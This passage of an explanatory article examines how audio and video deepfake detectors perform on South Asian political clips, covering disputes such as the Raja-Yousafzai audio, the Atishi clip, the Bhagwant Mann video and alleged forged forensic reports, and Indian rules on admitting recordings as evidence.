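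Music also affected the tests on the Biden clip. Soch Fact Check found that one TrueMedia.org detector gave the clip a 49 per cent score for AI generation, then 100 per cent with the music removed. Removing the music may have uncovered traces of synthesis, but software that separates music from speech can also leave artefacts, so the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. Full Fact didn't quote online detectors in its check of the clip because it had found them inconsistent.

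#### Urdu and Indian languages

Many detectors were trained mainly on English. Sharma and colleagues tested the published versions of AASIST and RawNet2 on real and synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. On Urdu, AASIST had an equal error rate of 63 per cent with one speech generator and 78 per cent with another. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so AASIST tended to rate real Urdu speech as more suspicious than synthetic speech. RawNet2's error rate was about 50 per cent on Urdu. On Hindi, it was 14.5 per cent with one generator and 48.5 per cent with the other.

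Better training data has begun to appear. *IndicSynth* provides about 4,000 hours of synthetic speech. An Urdu dataset from 2024 contains 16,830 fake clips made with text from Urdu news sources, according to *Hindi audio-video-Deepfake (HAV-DF)* (2024). *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) presents about 27 hours of real and fake speech from 50 speakers in Indian English, which many politicians mix with their other languages.

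WITNESS has found similar gaps in other countries. Its specialists struggled with two recordings from Sudan, one in a local language their tool couldn't process and a walkie-talkie recording that sounded so unlike the training data. Overlapping speech hampered their analysis of an alleged call between an Indian politician and an influencer. anlen and Wojciak also report that one tool wrongly flagged a recording of Ghana's president, but human analysts caught the error. They acknowledge, though, that fact-checkers may have little besides detectors to go on when a phone call is fabricated.

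#### The best systems in 2026

Newer systems have largely solved the easier part of the problem, which is recognising a wholly synthetic recording in a clean or moderately compressed file. *Teffic-Audio* describes a commercial system that was right about 98.5 per cent of the time across *Speech DF Arena* (2025), a public leaderboard that combines 14 datasets. (*Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports its weakest result, 93 per cent, on one of two sets from a 2022 detection challenge.)

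Selvarajan and colleagues, at the company Neural Defend, tested their ARCAS 290M detector on more than 5.6 million recordings in November 2026. Its equal error rate was 0.14 per cent on speech compressed with Opus, the format WhatsApp uses for voice notes. The table gives some of its other results.

| Test recordings | Fakes caught | Real clips wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5: laboratory fakes, most of them compressed or sent over phone links | 99.94% | 0.16% |
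| ML-ITW: clips of public figures from social media | 78.8% | 4.3% |
| ML-ITW, Hindi only | 79.1% | 0.3% |
| EchoFake: recordings played through a loudspeaker and recorded again | 57.6% | 0.6% |
| LlamaPartialSpoof: less than a tenth of the clip is fake | 4.0% | 0.0% |

*ML-ITW* is probably the closest of these to a viral political clip. Its recordings come from seven platforms and are in 14 languages, including Hindi but not Urdu (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026). Eleven academic detectors had equal error rates of 40 to 50 per cent on them, barely better than guessing, while ARCAS reached 11 per cent. Its results imply that it is about 18.5 times as likely to flag a fake recording as a genuine one. At that ratio, a flagged clip is 82 per cent likely to be fake if 20 per cent of disputed clips are fake, but only 49 per cent likely if 5 per cent are.

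A clean result from ARCAS is less useful than a flag, because ARCAS misses about a fifth of the fakes in ML-ITW. Most of the missed fakes received very low scores, so lowering the threshold slightly wouldn't catch them. A flag appears even more reliable for Hindi, but Li and colleagues caution that their samples for some languages are small.

Re-recording a call through a loudspeaker, as a leaker might do to stay anonymous, makes a fake harder to detect. The detector ARCAS caught 99.8 per cent of fakes in the EchoFake dataset before replay and 57.6 per cent afterwards. It still identified more than 99 per cent of replayed real speech as real, so with this detector, replay mainly helps forgers and rarely makes an honest recording look fake.

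Small changes are even harder to detect. In a real 32-minute conversation, ten seconds of cloned speech would make up about 0.5 per cent of the file but could change its whole meaning. ARCAS gives one verdict for an entire recording, so it would very probably miss the cloned speech. Selvarajan and colleagues recommend analysing such recordings in segments. In another test, of single-word edits, ARCAS caught about a third. It caught all of them when the editing software had also passed the whole file through a neural codec, a program that uses AI to compress sound, so it was apparently detecting the codec rather than the changed word.

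*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that some neural codecs, when they compress speech heavily, mainly make detectors worse at recognising real speech as real. If phone and messaging companies adopt such codecs, detectors could mistake more genuine recordings for synthetic ones.

Simpler detectors remain fragile even with older kinds of compression. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, found that one detector's error rate rose from 9.5 to 23.5 per cent when they tested it on types of compression absent from its training data. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) reports error rates above 50 per cent in heavy noise for a detector not retrained for such conditions. A fact-checker's free tool may perform more like these detectors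 than like the best commercial systems.

ARCAS also caught 741,577 of 741,594 fakes from *IndicSynth* in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. But this test contained no real speech, so a detector that flagged every file would have scored even better. In another test, ARCAS wrongly flagged 22 per cent of real Polish recordings, but less than 5 per cent in every other language tested. Selvarajan and colleagues don't report how often it flags real Urdu speech. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how strongly a flag suggests that an Urdu recording is fake.

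### The Raja and Yousafzai audio

The recording of an alleged quarrel between PTI's Salman Akram Raja and Mashal Yousafzai was hard for an examiner to assess. It appeared on 10 August 2026 and lasts only 51 seconds. The voice attributed to Raja responds to accusations of taking money by calling his life an "open book". Soch Fact Check found no news report that supplied the original file, its metadata or a chain of custody. Raja and Yousafzai didn't answer when Soch asked whether the voices were theirs.

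Soch therefore relied on three detection services. DeepFake-O-Meter, from the University at Buffalo, runs several detectors on the same file. Hive Moderation automatically scores a recording in segments. GODDS, from Northwestern University, combines 70 audio detectors with the opinions of two human analysts.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepFake-O-Meter, six detectors | Scores for AI of 79.1%, 96.9%, 99.9% and, from three detectors, 100% |
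| Hive Moderation | 61.5% likelihood of AI-generated speech at nine seconds |
| GODDS, whole recording | 45 of 70 detectors called it likely fake |
| GODDS, first 25 seconds | 63 of 70 |
| GODDS, second half | 39 of 70 |
| GODDS, human analysts | Several signs of manipulation; likely AI-generated |

Soch concluded that the recording was "likely fake". That is a reasonable judgement, but the evidence is weaker than the scores near 100 per cent suggest. AASIST gave the score of 99.9 per cent, and RawNet2 gave one of the scores of 100 per cent. Neither detector did better than guessing on Urdu in the tests by Sharma and colleagues. DeepFake-O-Meter may run improved versions, but if it runs the published ones, AASIST could easily have given a high score to real Urdu speech. Several of the six detectors may also share training data, so their agreement shouldn't count as six separate pieces of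 evidence.

The Wasim Akram clips help interpret the GODDS result because Soch had established that they were fake by finding the source videos. For seven of them, between 23 and 55 of the 70 audio detectors rated the clip likely fake, with an average of about 39. The Raja recording, which 45 detectors rated likely fake, is therefore typical of a fake. But Soch didn't publish results for real Pakistani recordings of similar quality. The 45 would be strong evidence of fakery if about 10 detectors usually rated such recordings likely fake, but hardly any evidence if about 40 usually did.

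The GODDS analysts also judged that the two halves were separate recordings joined together, because their background noise differed and the first half had no detectable noise. Different backgrounds would be suspicious in a phone call, but people in WhatsApp groups often argue by exchanging voice notes recorded in different places. Two genuine voice notes played one after the other would also have different backgrounds and an abrupt join. The absence of noise in the first half is more suspicious, although a quiet room and a phone's noise suppression could produce something similar.

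It is also possible that only the first half is synthetic, given the large difference between the two. GODDS didn't establish whether AI had generated the entire recording or somebody had combined AI speech with real audio. None of the tests could show whether Yousafzai had ever made the accusations in other words. If the exchange did take place in a party WhatsApp group, any other member could check their own copies of the voice notes.

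## When laboratories disagree and reports are forged

Two laboratories can report opposite results on what sounds like the same recording without either making a mistake. They may have examined different copies or answered different questions, and a politician or editor may then have overstated their findings. To judge between them, it helps to know who paid for each test, which file the laboratory examined, what the client asked, and whether anyone published the full report.

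### The chief justice and two echoes

In November 2021 Fact Focus, an investigative website run by the Pakistani journalist Ahmad Noorani, published a short recording. In it, a voice attributed to Saqib Nisar, Pakistan's chief justice until January 2019, told another man that Nawaz Sharif and his daughter Maryam had to be punished so that Imran Khan could come to power. A court had convicted both Sharifs in July 2018, weeks before the election that made Khan prime minister. If genuine, the recording would have supported their party's complaint that judges had helped to remove its leader.

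Garrett Discovery, an American company that Fact Focus had commissioned to examine the file, found no editing. In December a second American company, Primeau Forensics, concluded that the clip came from at least two sources, according to The Express Tribune's *Nisar’s audio leak ‘doctored’* (2021). The echo differed between the first and second parts, so Primeau thought they had probably been recorded in different places.

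Both findings could be correct, because a spliced clip that somebody re-records has a clean file structure but keeps the change in echo.

Echo can also change without any editing, for example when a speaker switches a phone to loudspeaker or walks into another room. Even a real cut may leave genuine words on either side. So neither Primeau's finding nor Garrett Discovery's established whether Nisar had called for the Sharifs' punishment.

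Abid Khan reported for ARY News, in *Forensic test proves Saqib Nisar’s audio as ‘fabricated’, claims Azhar Siddique*, that Nisar called the audio doctored and also said the voice wasn't his. A clip spliced together from Nisar's real words would contain his voice, so Primeau's finding supports the claim of doctoring but not the claim about the voice.

Each side nevertheless had a result it could present as final. The Express Tribune opened its story by saying that the PML-N's "grand scheme" to discredit Nisar seemed to have failed, although a journalist had published the clip. Even earlier, the lawyer Azhar Siddique had claimed that journalists in Pakistan and Britain had obtained a test proving the clip was fake. He promised that the report would come out in a few days, so the public heard its conclusion before anyone could check the reasoning.

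Fact Focus had an interest in a result that supported its scoop. The Express Tribune identified Primeau's client only as "a local media company" and didn't explain which copy of the clip the company had supplied. It did list Primeau's experience, which included more than 5,000 investigations and testimony in over 500 American court cases. That is a good reason to think the examiners were competent, but they could still have reached the wrong answer if they were given a poor copy.

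Paying for a test also lets a client choose which results the public sees. Suppose a clip is genuine but noisy, and each laboratory has a one in five chance of mistakenly reporting a splice. If a client tries five laboratories and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reports a splice is about 67 per cent. The client can publish that report and keep the others private. Nobody has shown that either client did this in the Nisar case. The risk would be smaller if clients announced each test before it began.

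India had a similar dispute in April 2011, long before voice cloning was a plausible explanation. Shanti Bhushan, a former law minister, had just joined a committee to draft an anti-corruption law when a CD reached the press. The voices on it, attributed to Bhushan and two politicians, discussed using money to influence a judge. Bhushan called the CD a fabrication. Truth Labs, a private laboratory that his side consulted, found that the recording had been doctored, but a government laboratory told the Delhi police that it had found no tampering.

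### One word in the Delhi Assembly

Atishi, a former chief minister of Delhi, led the AAP opposition in the Delhi Assembly in January 2026. On 6 January she spoke there during a discussion about commemorating Guru Tegh Bahadur, the ninth of the ten Sikh Gurus. The next day Kapil Mishra, a BJP minister in Delhi, posted a short captioned clip of her and accused her of insulting the Gurus. Such an insult would hurt AAP most in the Indian state of Punjab, which it governs. Most people there are Sikhs, and an election is due in early 2027.

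Police in Jalandhar, Punjab, opened a case over the clip. On 9 January they announced that the state's Forensic Science Laboratory in Mohali had found it "tampered with", according to ThePrint's *Punjab cops book Oppn leaders for sharing ‘tampered’ Atishi clip* (2026). Eight days later the Assembly's Speaker, Vijender Gupta of the BJP, presented a report from another laboratory that found no tampering. The Indian news agency IANS's *Atishi video clip row* (2026) describes how Gupta obtained the report.

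| | Punjab's report | The Delhi Assembly's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who requested it | Police under an AAP government | A BJP Speaker, after the opposition demanded an inquiry |
| What the laboratory examined | The clip that Mishra had posted | The Assembly's own recording |
| What it reportedly found | Atishi doesn't say "Guru", and the captions add words she didn't speak | Nobody had altered the video |
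| What the public got | A summary from the Punjab government | Passages that Gupta read out, from a report he described as public |

These findings could both be correct if Mishra's clip added a false caption to genuine sound and pictures from the Assembly. The Punjab laboratory could then have objected to the caption, while the Delhi Assembly's laboratory cleared a recording that had no caption.

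Tehelka's *Doctored or Disputed?* reported that the Punjab Police made a stronger claim in a submission to the Assembly, alleging that somebody had rearranged the clip's audio and visuals. An examiner could test this quickly by comparing the clip with the Assembly's recording, but police sources told ThePrint that they had examined only the clip. The Statesman's *Delhi speaker disputes Mohali FSL findings, claims Atishi video authentic* (2026) reported that Gupta maintained the official proceedings matched the clip. The allegation of rearranged footage is therefore weaker than the complaint about the captions.

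#### What nobody disputed

AAP accepted that Atishi had spoken in the Assembly and that the voice was hers. In the party's 13 January press release, *Fact-checkers across country should tell public* (2026), Delhi AAP president Saurabh Bharadwaj asked whether she had said the word "Guru" in the clip that Mishra shared. He predicted that the BJP would get a laboratory to confirm her voice and avoid that question.

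He was partly right. *Atishi video sparks Delhi-Punjab clash*, in The Pioneer, quotes the passage that Gupta read out, which describes a frame-by-frame search for alterations but doesn't identify the disputed word. Gupta added that the footage matched the Assembly's verbatim record. That is more relevant, because the record should contain a written version of what Atishi said, although the person transcribing a noisy session can also mishear a word.

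Politicians on both sides then overstated the results. Delhi's chief minister, Rekha Gupta, said the Assembly's report confirmed a "shameful, undignified" remark, and Mishra claimed that it established Atishi's "sin". A test for tampering can't establish either. Punjab's chief minister, Bhagwant Mann of AAP, replied that forensic examination had already cleared Atishi and that the court had made its position clear.

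A court in Jalandhar had ordered the clip removed from social media on 15 January, after considering the Punjab laboratory's report. The Speaker said the order was interim and nobody had a chance to challenge the report first. If so, the order adds little independent evidence, because the judge relied on the same report that AAP was already quoting. The Speaker also complained that Punjab's investigators hadn't taken a sample of Atishi's voice, but that didn't matter once AAP had admitted the voice was hers.

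A better test, requiring no forensic software, would be to play the clearest audio from the Assembly to a dozen people who speak her language and haven't followed the dispute, and ask each to write down what they hear. They shouldn't see the captions, because people often hear an unclear word as the one in the caption. AAP had a good idea when it asked fact-checkers around the country to listen for themselves, but it also told them which word to listen for.

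Punjab's police also used the state laboratory's report in a case that involved opponents of the state government. Sukhpal Singh Khaira, a Congress legislator in Punjab, announced that the police had opened the case against him, a party colleague and Sukhbir Singh Badal, another opposition leader, for sharing Mishra's post. He called the case bogus. The Speaker responded to Punjab's actions by announcing that he would seek an investigation by the national government's CBI.

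### The video of Bhagwant Mann

In a video that spread in October 2025, a man who looked like Mann sprinkled alcohol on pictures of the Sikh Gurus. Punjab's police opened a case against Jagman Samra, an activist living in Canada who allegedly circulated it first.

The Akal Takht in Amritsar, the highest seat of temporal authority for Sikhs, took up a complaint about the video. Its acting head, Kuldeep Singh Gargaj, got his post from a committee that manages Sikh temples. The Shiromani Akali Dal, a rival of AAP, has long dominated that committee. Gargaj's predecessor lost the post in March 2025, a few months after punishing the Akali Dal's president, Sukhbir Singh Badal, for religious misconduct, according to The Wire (2026). AAP therefore accuses Gargaj of serving Badal. Gargaj denies this and points out that representatives of several other Sikh groups attended the meeting where he condemned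 Mann.

#### From an AI claim to an edict

Mann appeared before the Akal Takht on 15 January 2026 and said the video was fake and AI-generated. According to a statement reported by Babushahi, a Punjab news site, he also said a court order had found the video false. Gargaj replied that he had read the order and that the court had not called for any forensic test.

Mann offered to accept an examination at a laboratory of Gargaj's choosing. Gargaj instead asked him to name two laboratories, and the Akal Takht followed up with a letter on 27 January. The Akal Takht says that neither Mann nor his office answered. By not answering, Mann missed a good chance to agree on an examiner before anyone knew the result. He could argue that he had already left the choice to Gargaj, but that would make it harder for him to object to the laboratories Gargaj chose.

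The Akal Takht then arranged two tests of its own. The laboratories reported on 27 May and 13 June that the video was authentic, with no sign of tampering or AI generation. On 15 June the Akal Takht declared Mann a "Guru Dokhi", or betrayer of the Guru, and told Sikhs not to associate with him. The Tribune's *Akal Takht declares CM ‘Guru Dokhi’* (2026) reported that Sikh clergy had never done this to a sitting chief minister. The clergy had a separate quarrel with Mann over a sacrilege law that his government had passed in April without their consent.

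Gargaj said the laboratories were recognised by the national government and willing to defend their work in court. He didn't name them to The Tribune, though he said one had reported on the Manipur tapes. Several laboratories have examined those recordings, so that detail isn't enough to identify it.

He also told the newspaper that the clip "features no one else but Mann". AAP's spokesman, Baltej Pannu, objected that the laboratories had found the footage authentic without identifying the man in it. If Pannu described the reports correctly, his objection was strong, because an unedited video of a lookalike would pass both tests.

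#### The 1,191 frames

The Punjab government announced its own results three days after the edict. Harpal Cheema, a state minister, told reporters that two laboratories had studied 1,191 frames of the video and found that the man in it wasn't Mann. They estimated that the man was about five feet ten inches tall, two inches taller than Mann, according to IANS's *Technical analysis established individual seen in video not CM Mann* (2026). Cheema also cited differences in the face, shoulders and posture.

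At the usual 25 or 30 frames per second, 1,191 frames make up only 40 to 48 seconds of video. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so if the camera angle made the man look too tall, it would have done so in nearly all of them. In a message that evening, Mann wrongly called the frames "1191 different angles", which suggests 1,191 separate views of the man.

The height estimate could be better evidence, since it bears on who the man is. To measure someone's height from a video, an examiner needs an object of known size in the same part of the room, and has to allow for shoes, posture and lens distortion. An error of two inches is quite possible. IANS's account gives no margin of error for Cheema's estimate, so it is hard to tell whether the difference is meaningful.

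In the same message, Mann conceded that the footage might not be AI-generated and suggested that somebody had paid a lookalike, according to ThePrint's *Analysed from ‘1191 angles’, not me in video sprinkling alcohol* (2026). This brought his position closer to the findings of the Akal Takht's laboratories than either side acknowledged.

| | The Akal Takht's reports | The Punjab government's reports |
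|---|---|---|
| Question | Has anyone altered or synthesised the footage? | Is the man in it Mann? |
| Announced answer | No | No |
| Time after the video first spread | More than seven months | About eight months, but three days after the edict |
| Laboratories | Two, described as government-recognised | Two, described as government-recognised |

Neither answer contradicts the other, and an unaltered video of an impersonator would make both correct.

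Cheema said that the government's laboratories were independent and outside Punjab. But NDTV's *Haryana Cops Say Forensic Report On Bhagwant Mann Video Fabricated, File Case* reported that AAP ministers avoided naming them or sharing the full reports. This was a serious omission because India's government publishes a list of the laboratories it has approved to examine electronic evidence, so a reporter with the names could have checked part of Cheema's claim in a few minutes.

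On the day Cheema presented the results, Badal alleged that a senior Punjab police officer had gone to Gurugram, a city in the neighbouring state of Haryana, to obtain favourable reports. Badal said he had phoned the officer, who confirmed being in Gurugram but said the trip was for another cybercrime investigation.

#### The arrests in Gurugram

On 23 June police in Gurugram opened a criminal case and arrested two men over what they called forged forensic reports. Jaspreet Singh, who works in digital forensics, made the complaint. The fullest account is *FIR alleges pressure to declare Punjab CM video ‘AI-generated’; two arrested* (Vashistha, 2026), written for PTC News, a Punjabi channel long associated with the Badal family.

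Singh alleged that people who introduced themselves as senior Punjab officials called him to a hotel on the night of 15 June, hours after the edict. They wanted a report concluding that the video was fake or AI-generated and that the man in it wasn't Mann. He said he told them that the video's quality was too poor for a definite conclusion and that he wasn't a certified expert in such analysis. By his account, they kept pressing him, put 10 lakh (1 million) rupees in cash in his car against his wishes, and threatened him when he later raised objections.

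He also alleged that others then prepared reports in the names of Cipher Sentinel Lab and Cyberyan Labs. He said drafts went back and forth on WhatsApp, and the writers kept changing them until they reached the required conclusion.

Accounts of the money and of Singh's role differ. Vashistha says the officials introduced Singh to people who could arrange the reports. According to IANS's *Bhagwant Mann video row* (2026), Singh told investigators that he engaged the two cyber experts himself. The Tribune's *Two held in Gurugram over ‘fabricated’ report favouring Mann* (2026) reports that, according to the police document, officials paid the 10 lakh rupees to employees of the two laboratories. Depending on the account, Singh could be a witness who refused to cooperate or someone who took part and then changed his mind.

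Naveen Sharma, an assistant commissioner of police, told The Indian Express that neither laboratory existed and that neither suspect worked for any forensic laboratory, as The Wire recounted. According to the same report, both men were contract employees of the National Investigation Agency, a national government body. Their employment there doesn't show that the agency had anything to do with the laboratory reports.

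Mann replied that the BJP, the Akali Dal and Congress had united against him and were targeting the laboratory. This was a weak answer to the claim that there was no laboratory, which he could have countered much better with a registration document, an address and a list of equipment.

Haryana has a BJP government, so its police answer to one of AAP's rivals, just as Punjab's police answer to AAP. The Tribune reported that Badal publicly thanked Haryana's chief minister for the case. Haryana's police had a political reason to pursue it quickly and describe it dramatically. But that motive doesn't make the allegations false, and some of the evidence they described doesn't require trusting the police.

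Gurugram police obtained the hotel's entry register and security camera footage, and said that these showed two Punjab police officials visiting. They planned to summon both, according to ThePrint's *Video row* (2026). A hotel has no obvious stake in Punjab's politics, and two separate records are harder to fake than one. The records could confirm that the officials visited the hotel, but not what they wanted there.

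Other evidence came from politicians. Bikram Singh Majithia, a senior Akali Dal leader, posted what he presented as WhatsApp messages about the drafts, a video of officials meeting Singh, and a confession by someone who had prepared a report. All of these need the same checks as the original video. Screenshots of chats are easy to fake, so the phones that police seized would be better evidence.

BJP spokesman R. P. Singh called the affair a "state-sponsored conspiracy" to protect Mann. The police case mentioned unidentified Punjab officials, but in the June accounts the police had not accused Mann of ordering a forged report. Punjab's health minister, Balbir Singh, dismissed the charges as bad politics by "defeated and disheartened people", according to IANS's *'Truth is before people'* (2026).

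#### The mask

Mann gave a more specific explanation at a press conference in Mohali on 25 June, two days after the arrests. He claimed that the man in the video was wearing a mask of Mann's face. He blamed Samra, whom he called a blackmailer, and said the video was filmed in a hotel room in Abbotsford, Canada. Mann said that he had not visited Canada since 2016 and that the video dated from after 2017–18.

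AAP published footage in which it pointed to lines at the edge of a mask and differences in skin tone. It also released a clip of a man it identified as Samra holding what it called a silicone mask of Mann, according to News Arena's *AAP claims 'silicone mask' used to frame CM Bhagwant Mann* (2026).

In a message reported in News Arena's *Canada-based man denies role in mask video, rejects Mann's claims* (2026), Samra denied all the allegations, saying he had never received such a mask or paid anyone to wear one. He also asked why Mann's side had needed a "fake" forensic report. According to the article, Mann had alleged that Samra brought the mask from Canada, which is puzzling if Samra then filmed the video in Canada.

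If the man wore a mask, comparing his face with Mann's would be almost useless, since a good mask should match. His height and build would matter much more. Lines and patches of colour in a compressed video are weak evidence of a mask because compression can produce both. Investigators would also need to know the history of AAP's clip of the mask. Even a genuine clip of Samra with a mask wouldn't show that anyone wore it in the earlier video.

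The claim about the hotel is more promising. An investigator could identify the room from its furniture, windows and fittings, then ask the hotel when it last redecorated. If the room is in Abbotsford and the furniture dates from after 2016, Mann's travel records could nearly clear him. If the room is in a place where Mann stayed, his account would be much harder to believe.

Anil Sareen, a BJP leader in Punjab, accused Mann of repeatedly changing his story, from AI to a mask. The Pioneer's *Viral video row* reported that Sareen also asked why, in eight months, the government hadn't sent the video to an accredited independent laboratory. The changes count against Mann only slightly, since an innocent man who doesn't know how a video was made may also guess wrong at first. Mann consistently denied being the person in the video.

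The delay is harder to explain. Mann controlled a police force, and his state's forensic laboratory tested the Atishi clip within days. If he was confident that the man in the video was someone else, an early and open examination of the hotel room and the man's height would have helped him.

#### What a forged report would mean

If the police are right, the evidence Mann's side presented is worthless, and the government loses its expert support for the claim that the man in the video isn't Mann. That wouldn't prove that the video is genuine or that Mann is in it.

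Officials might buy a forged report to protect a chief minister they know to be guilty. They might also do it for one they believe to be innocent, because an election is approaching and an honest examiner has told them that the video is too poor to clear anyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials would forge a report 30 per cent of the time if the man in the video was Mann and 15 per cent of the time if he wasn't. The forgery would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance that it was Mann at about 67 per cent. That is a real change but far from proof, and it would be smaller if the officials had acted without knowing the truth.

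One point in Singh's complaint helps Mann a little. If the video was too poor for a reliable opinion, the Akal Takht's laboratories may have been too confident in calling it authentic. But they could have had a better copy, and Singh himself said he lacked the certification to judge.

The investigation later involved a national agency, the Enforcement Directorate. On 19 October the directorate questioned the police commissioner of Ludhiana, Punjab's largest city, for more than four hours in what the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) called the fake forensic report case. Investigators question witnesses as well as suspects, so this doesn't show that the commissioner did anything wrong. The directorate's involvement means that somebody is examining the alleged payments, but AAP is unlikely to trust an agency of the BJP-led national government.

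### Finding an independent laboratory

Neither the state laboratory nor the central ones would look independent to everyone in Punjab. R. P. Singh of the BJP challenged Mann to send the video to a central laboratory in Hyderabad, Chandigarh, Pune or Bhopal, according to IANS's *BJP sharpens attack on Punjab CM Mann as forensic bribery scandal erupts* (2026). But Singh's party runs the government that controls those laboratories. A private laboratory doesn't answer to a minister, but its client may bring it more work if the client likes the result.

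Courts also have to choose between laboratories. In December 2025, in a case about alleged intimidation before local elections in Punjab, a lawyer for Congress told the High Court that it couldn't rely on the state laboratory's report. The chief justice agreed that the central laboratory in Chandigarh should do the examination, PTC News (2025) reported.

Making a biased report easy to catch may be more practical than looking for a laboratory with no possible bias. Courts in England often require opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they disagree and why. In Mann's case, each side could choose one laboratory. Both would receive the same file, with a published hash to prove it, and the same written questions: whether anyone edited the footage, whether it shows signs of a mask, and how tall the man is, with a margin of error. Each would publish its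 measurements with its conclusion, so that a third examiner could repeat the measurements.

Some pressure for openness has come from outside the two camps. In July 2026 Giani Harpreet Singh, who leads a breakaway faction of the Akali Dal, urged Mann to tell the Sikh public the truth about the forensic report, according to Punjabi Jagran (2026). He also questioned the Akal Takht's report.

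## Courts in India

Laboratories give opinions on a recording, but a judge decides first whether it is admissible, meaning that the court may consider it, and then how much weight it deserves. A leaked clip can convince many people and still be inadmissible because nobody will admit to having made it.

Indian judges set the basic rules for admitting tape recordings as evidence. In *R.M. Malkani v. State of Maharashtra* (1973), prosecutors accused Bombay's coroner of demanding a bribe from a doctor. Police had attached a recorder to another doctor's telephone with that doctor's permission. The Supreme Court admitted the tape. It required that the conversation be relevant, that someone identify the voice, and that the prosecution prove the tape accurate by ruling out erasure. It also held that even an illegally obtained recording can be admissible.

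Indian courts can therefore admit a leaked call even if it was intercepted illegally. Some judges have become stricter since the Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to privacy in 2017. In 2019 the Bombay High Court ordered the destruction of recordings of calls that the CBI had intercepted unlawfully.

*Ram Singh v. Col. Ram Singh* (1985), a dispute over a state election in Haryana, produced a fuller list of requirements:

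- The person who made the recording, or somebody who knows the speaker, identifies the voice. If the speaker denies it, the court needs strict proof.
- The maker proves that the recording is accurate.
- The party relying on the recording rules out every possibility of tampering.
- The words are relevant to the case.
- Somebody has sealed the recording and kept it in safe or official custody.
- The voice is clearly audible.

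A clip from an anonymous account may meet only the requirements of relevance and audibility, because the others depend largely on someone who can describe making the recording and keeping it safe.

### The certificate for electronic records

Digital files must meet an additional requirement. In *Anvar P.V. v. P.K. Basheer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a copy of an electronic record is inadmissible without a signed certificate about the device that produced it. A later ruling relaxed this requirement for people who didn't control the device, but the court restored it in *Arjun Panditrao Khotkar v. Kailash Gorantyal* (2020). *Anvar* and *Khotkar*, like *Ram Singh*, began as challenges to election results.

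*Arjun Panditrao* gives a party who lacks the certificate two options. The owner of the original phone can bring it to court and testify that the recording was first stored on it. If whoever holds the device refuses to sign a certificate, the party can ask the judge to order one, and the judge can excuse a party who has done everything possible to get it. Neither option helps much with an anonymous leak, because a judge can't summon an unknown person.

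The current law is section 63 of the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam 2023, the evidence act that took effect in July 2024. Its certificate has two parts, one completed by the person in charge of the device, who identifies it by details such as make, model and serial number, and one signed by an expert. Both parts have a space for the file's hash and the method used to compute it, so that a court can check for later changes.

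A party worker who received a leaked clip on WhatsApp could honestly complete the first part of the certificate for their own phone. That would show which file the phone held, but not where the file came from. Even a certificate for the original device doesn't prove that the speech was real. A forger who played a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and recorded it on a phone could truthfully certify the phone, the file and the hash. The hash also can't reveal a cut made before it was computed.

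Section 57 of the same act treats an electronic record from proper custody as primary evidence "unless it is disputed." Even an untested denial therefore has a legal effect, because the party relying on the recording must then prove it by other means.

### Compelled voice samples

An examiner who compares voices needs a sample that everyone accepts as the speaker's. In *Ritesh Sinha v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a magistrate can order a person to provide one. The Constitution protects an accused person from having to testify against themselves, but the Court treated a voice sample as physical material for comparison, like a fingerprint. The ruling came almost a decade after the police asked for Sinha's voice sample.

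Parliament then wrote the power into section 349 of the Bharatiya Nagarik Suraksha Sanhita 2023, the new code of criminal procedure. The police must normally have arrested the person at some point in the investigation, but a magistrate can waive this by giving written reasons.

Getting a useful voice sample can still take time. In an unrelated case, the Supreme Court of India (2026) considered a request from Telangana's forensic laboratory for a transcript of the disputed clip. The laboratory wanted the transcript before recording the speaker because examiners find it easier to compare two recordings of the same words. The Court had ordered the test in December 2025 and was still dealing with the paperwork in February 2026.

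### The Manipur tapes

In May 2023 violence broke out in the north-eastern state of Manipur between the Meitei majority and the Kuki-Zo communities. It has killed at least 260 people and displaced more than 59,000, according to Scroll's *SC directs forensic examination of full audio clip*. N. Biren Singh of the BJP was then the state's chief minister and home minister, so the police reported to him.

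In 2024 The Wire published parts of a recording that its sources said they made at official premises associated with Singh. A voice attributed to him takes credit for how the conflict started and boasts of shielding people who had looted police weapons. The speaker also describes defying an order from Amit Shah, India's home minister, to stop using "bombs". The chief minister's office called the recording "doctored" but offered no proof.

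The Kuki Organisation for Human Rights Trust asked the Supreme Court of India to order an investigation under the Court's supervision, a much smaller request than a conviction. In its order of 8 November 2024, the Court nevertheless told the trust to file material showing that the recording was authentic before the Court would consider arguments based on it (*Kuki Organization for Human Rights Trust versus Union of India*, 2024).

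#### The 93 per cent figure

The trust's lawyer, Prashant Bhushan, hired Truth Labs, the private laboratory that had examined a disputed CD for his father, Shanti Bhushan, in 2011. The laboratory reported on 18 January 2025. The Wire quotes it as finding "a continuous recording" and a 93 per cent probability that the main speaker was the man in its samples of Singh's voice.

According to Newsreel Asia's *Analysis of Independent Forensic Report on ‘Manipur Tapes’* (2025), the examiners checked the file's headers, listened for breaks and inspected the waveform. They then compared how pitch and loudness rose and fell in words that occurred both in the recording and in YouTube videos of Singh. The 93 per cent figure came from a statistical test, and the laboratory also reported a likelihood ratio of 13.28.

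This ratio appears to be just 93 divided by 7, but the rates for the same speaker and for different speakers need not add up to 100 per cent. Newsreel Asia mentions no test on a large set of other Manipuri speakers that would supply the rate for different speakers.

Even if the ratio is right, someone who first thought it 10 per cent likely that the speaker was Singh should now think it about 60 per cent likely, not 93. The result is some evidence that the voice is Singh's, but it is less precise than the figure suggests.

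According to the trust's later account, Truth Labs was also wrong that the recording was continuous. Scroll's *Cannot say if audio clips allegedly linked to Manipur violence* reports that in November 2025 Bhushan still told the Court that the laboratory had found no editing. By April 2026 he accepted that somebody had cut the recording. Missing a cut is a different mistake from misidentifying a voice, but it is a reason to trust the examiners less.

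#### What the official laboratories found

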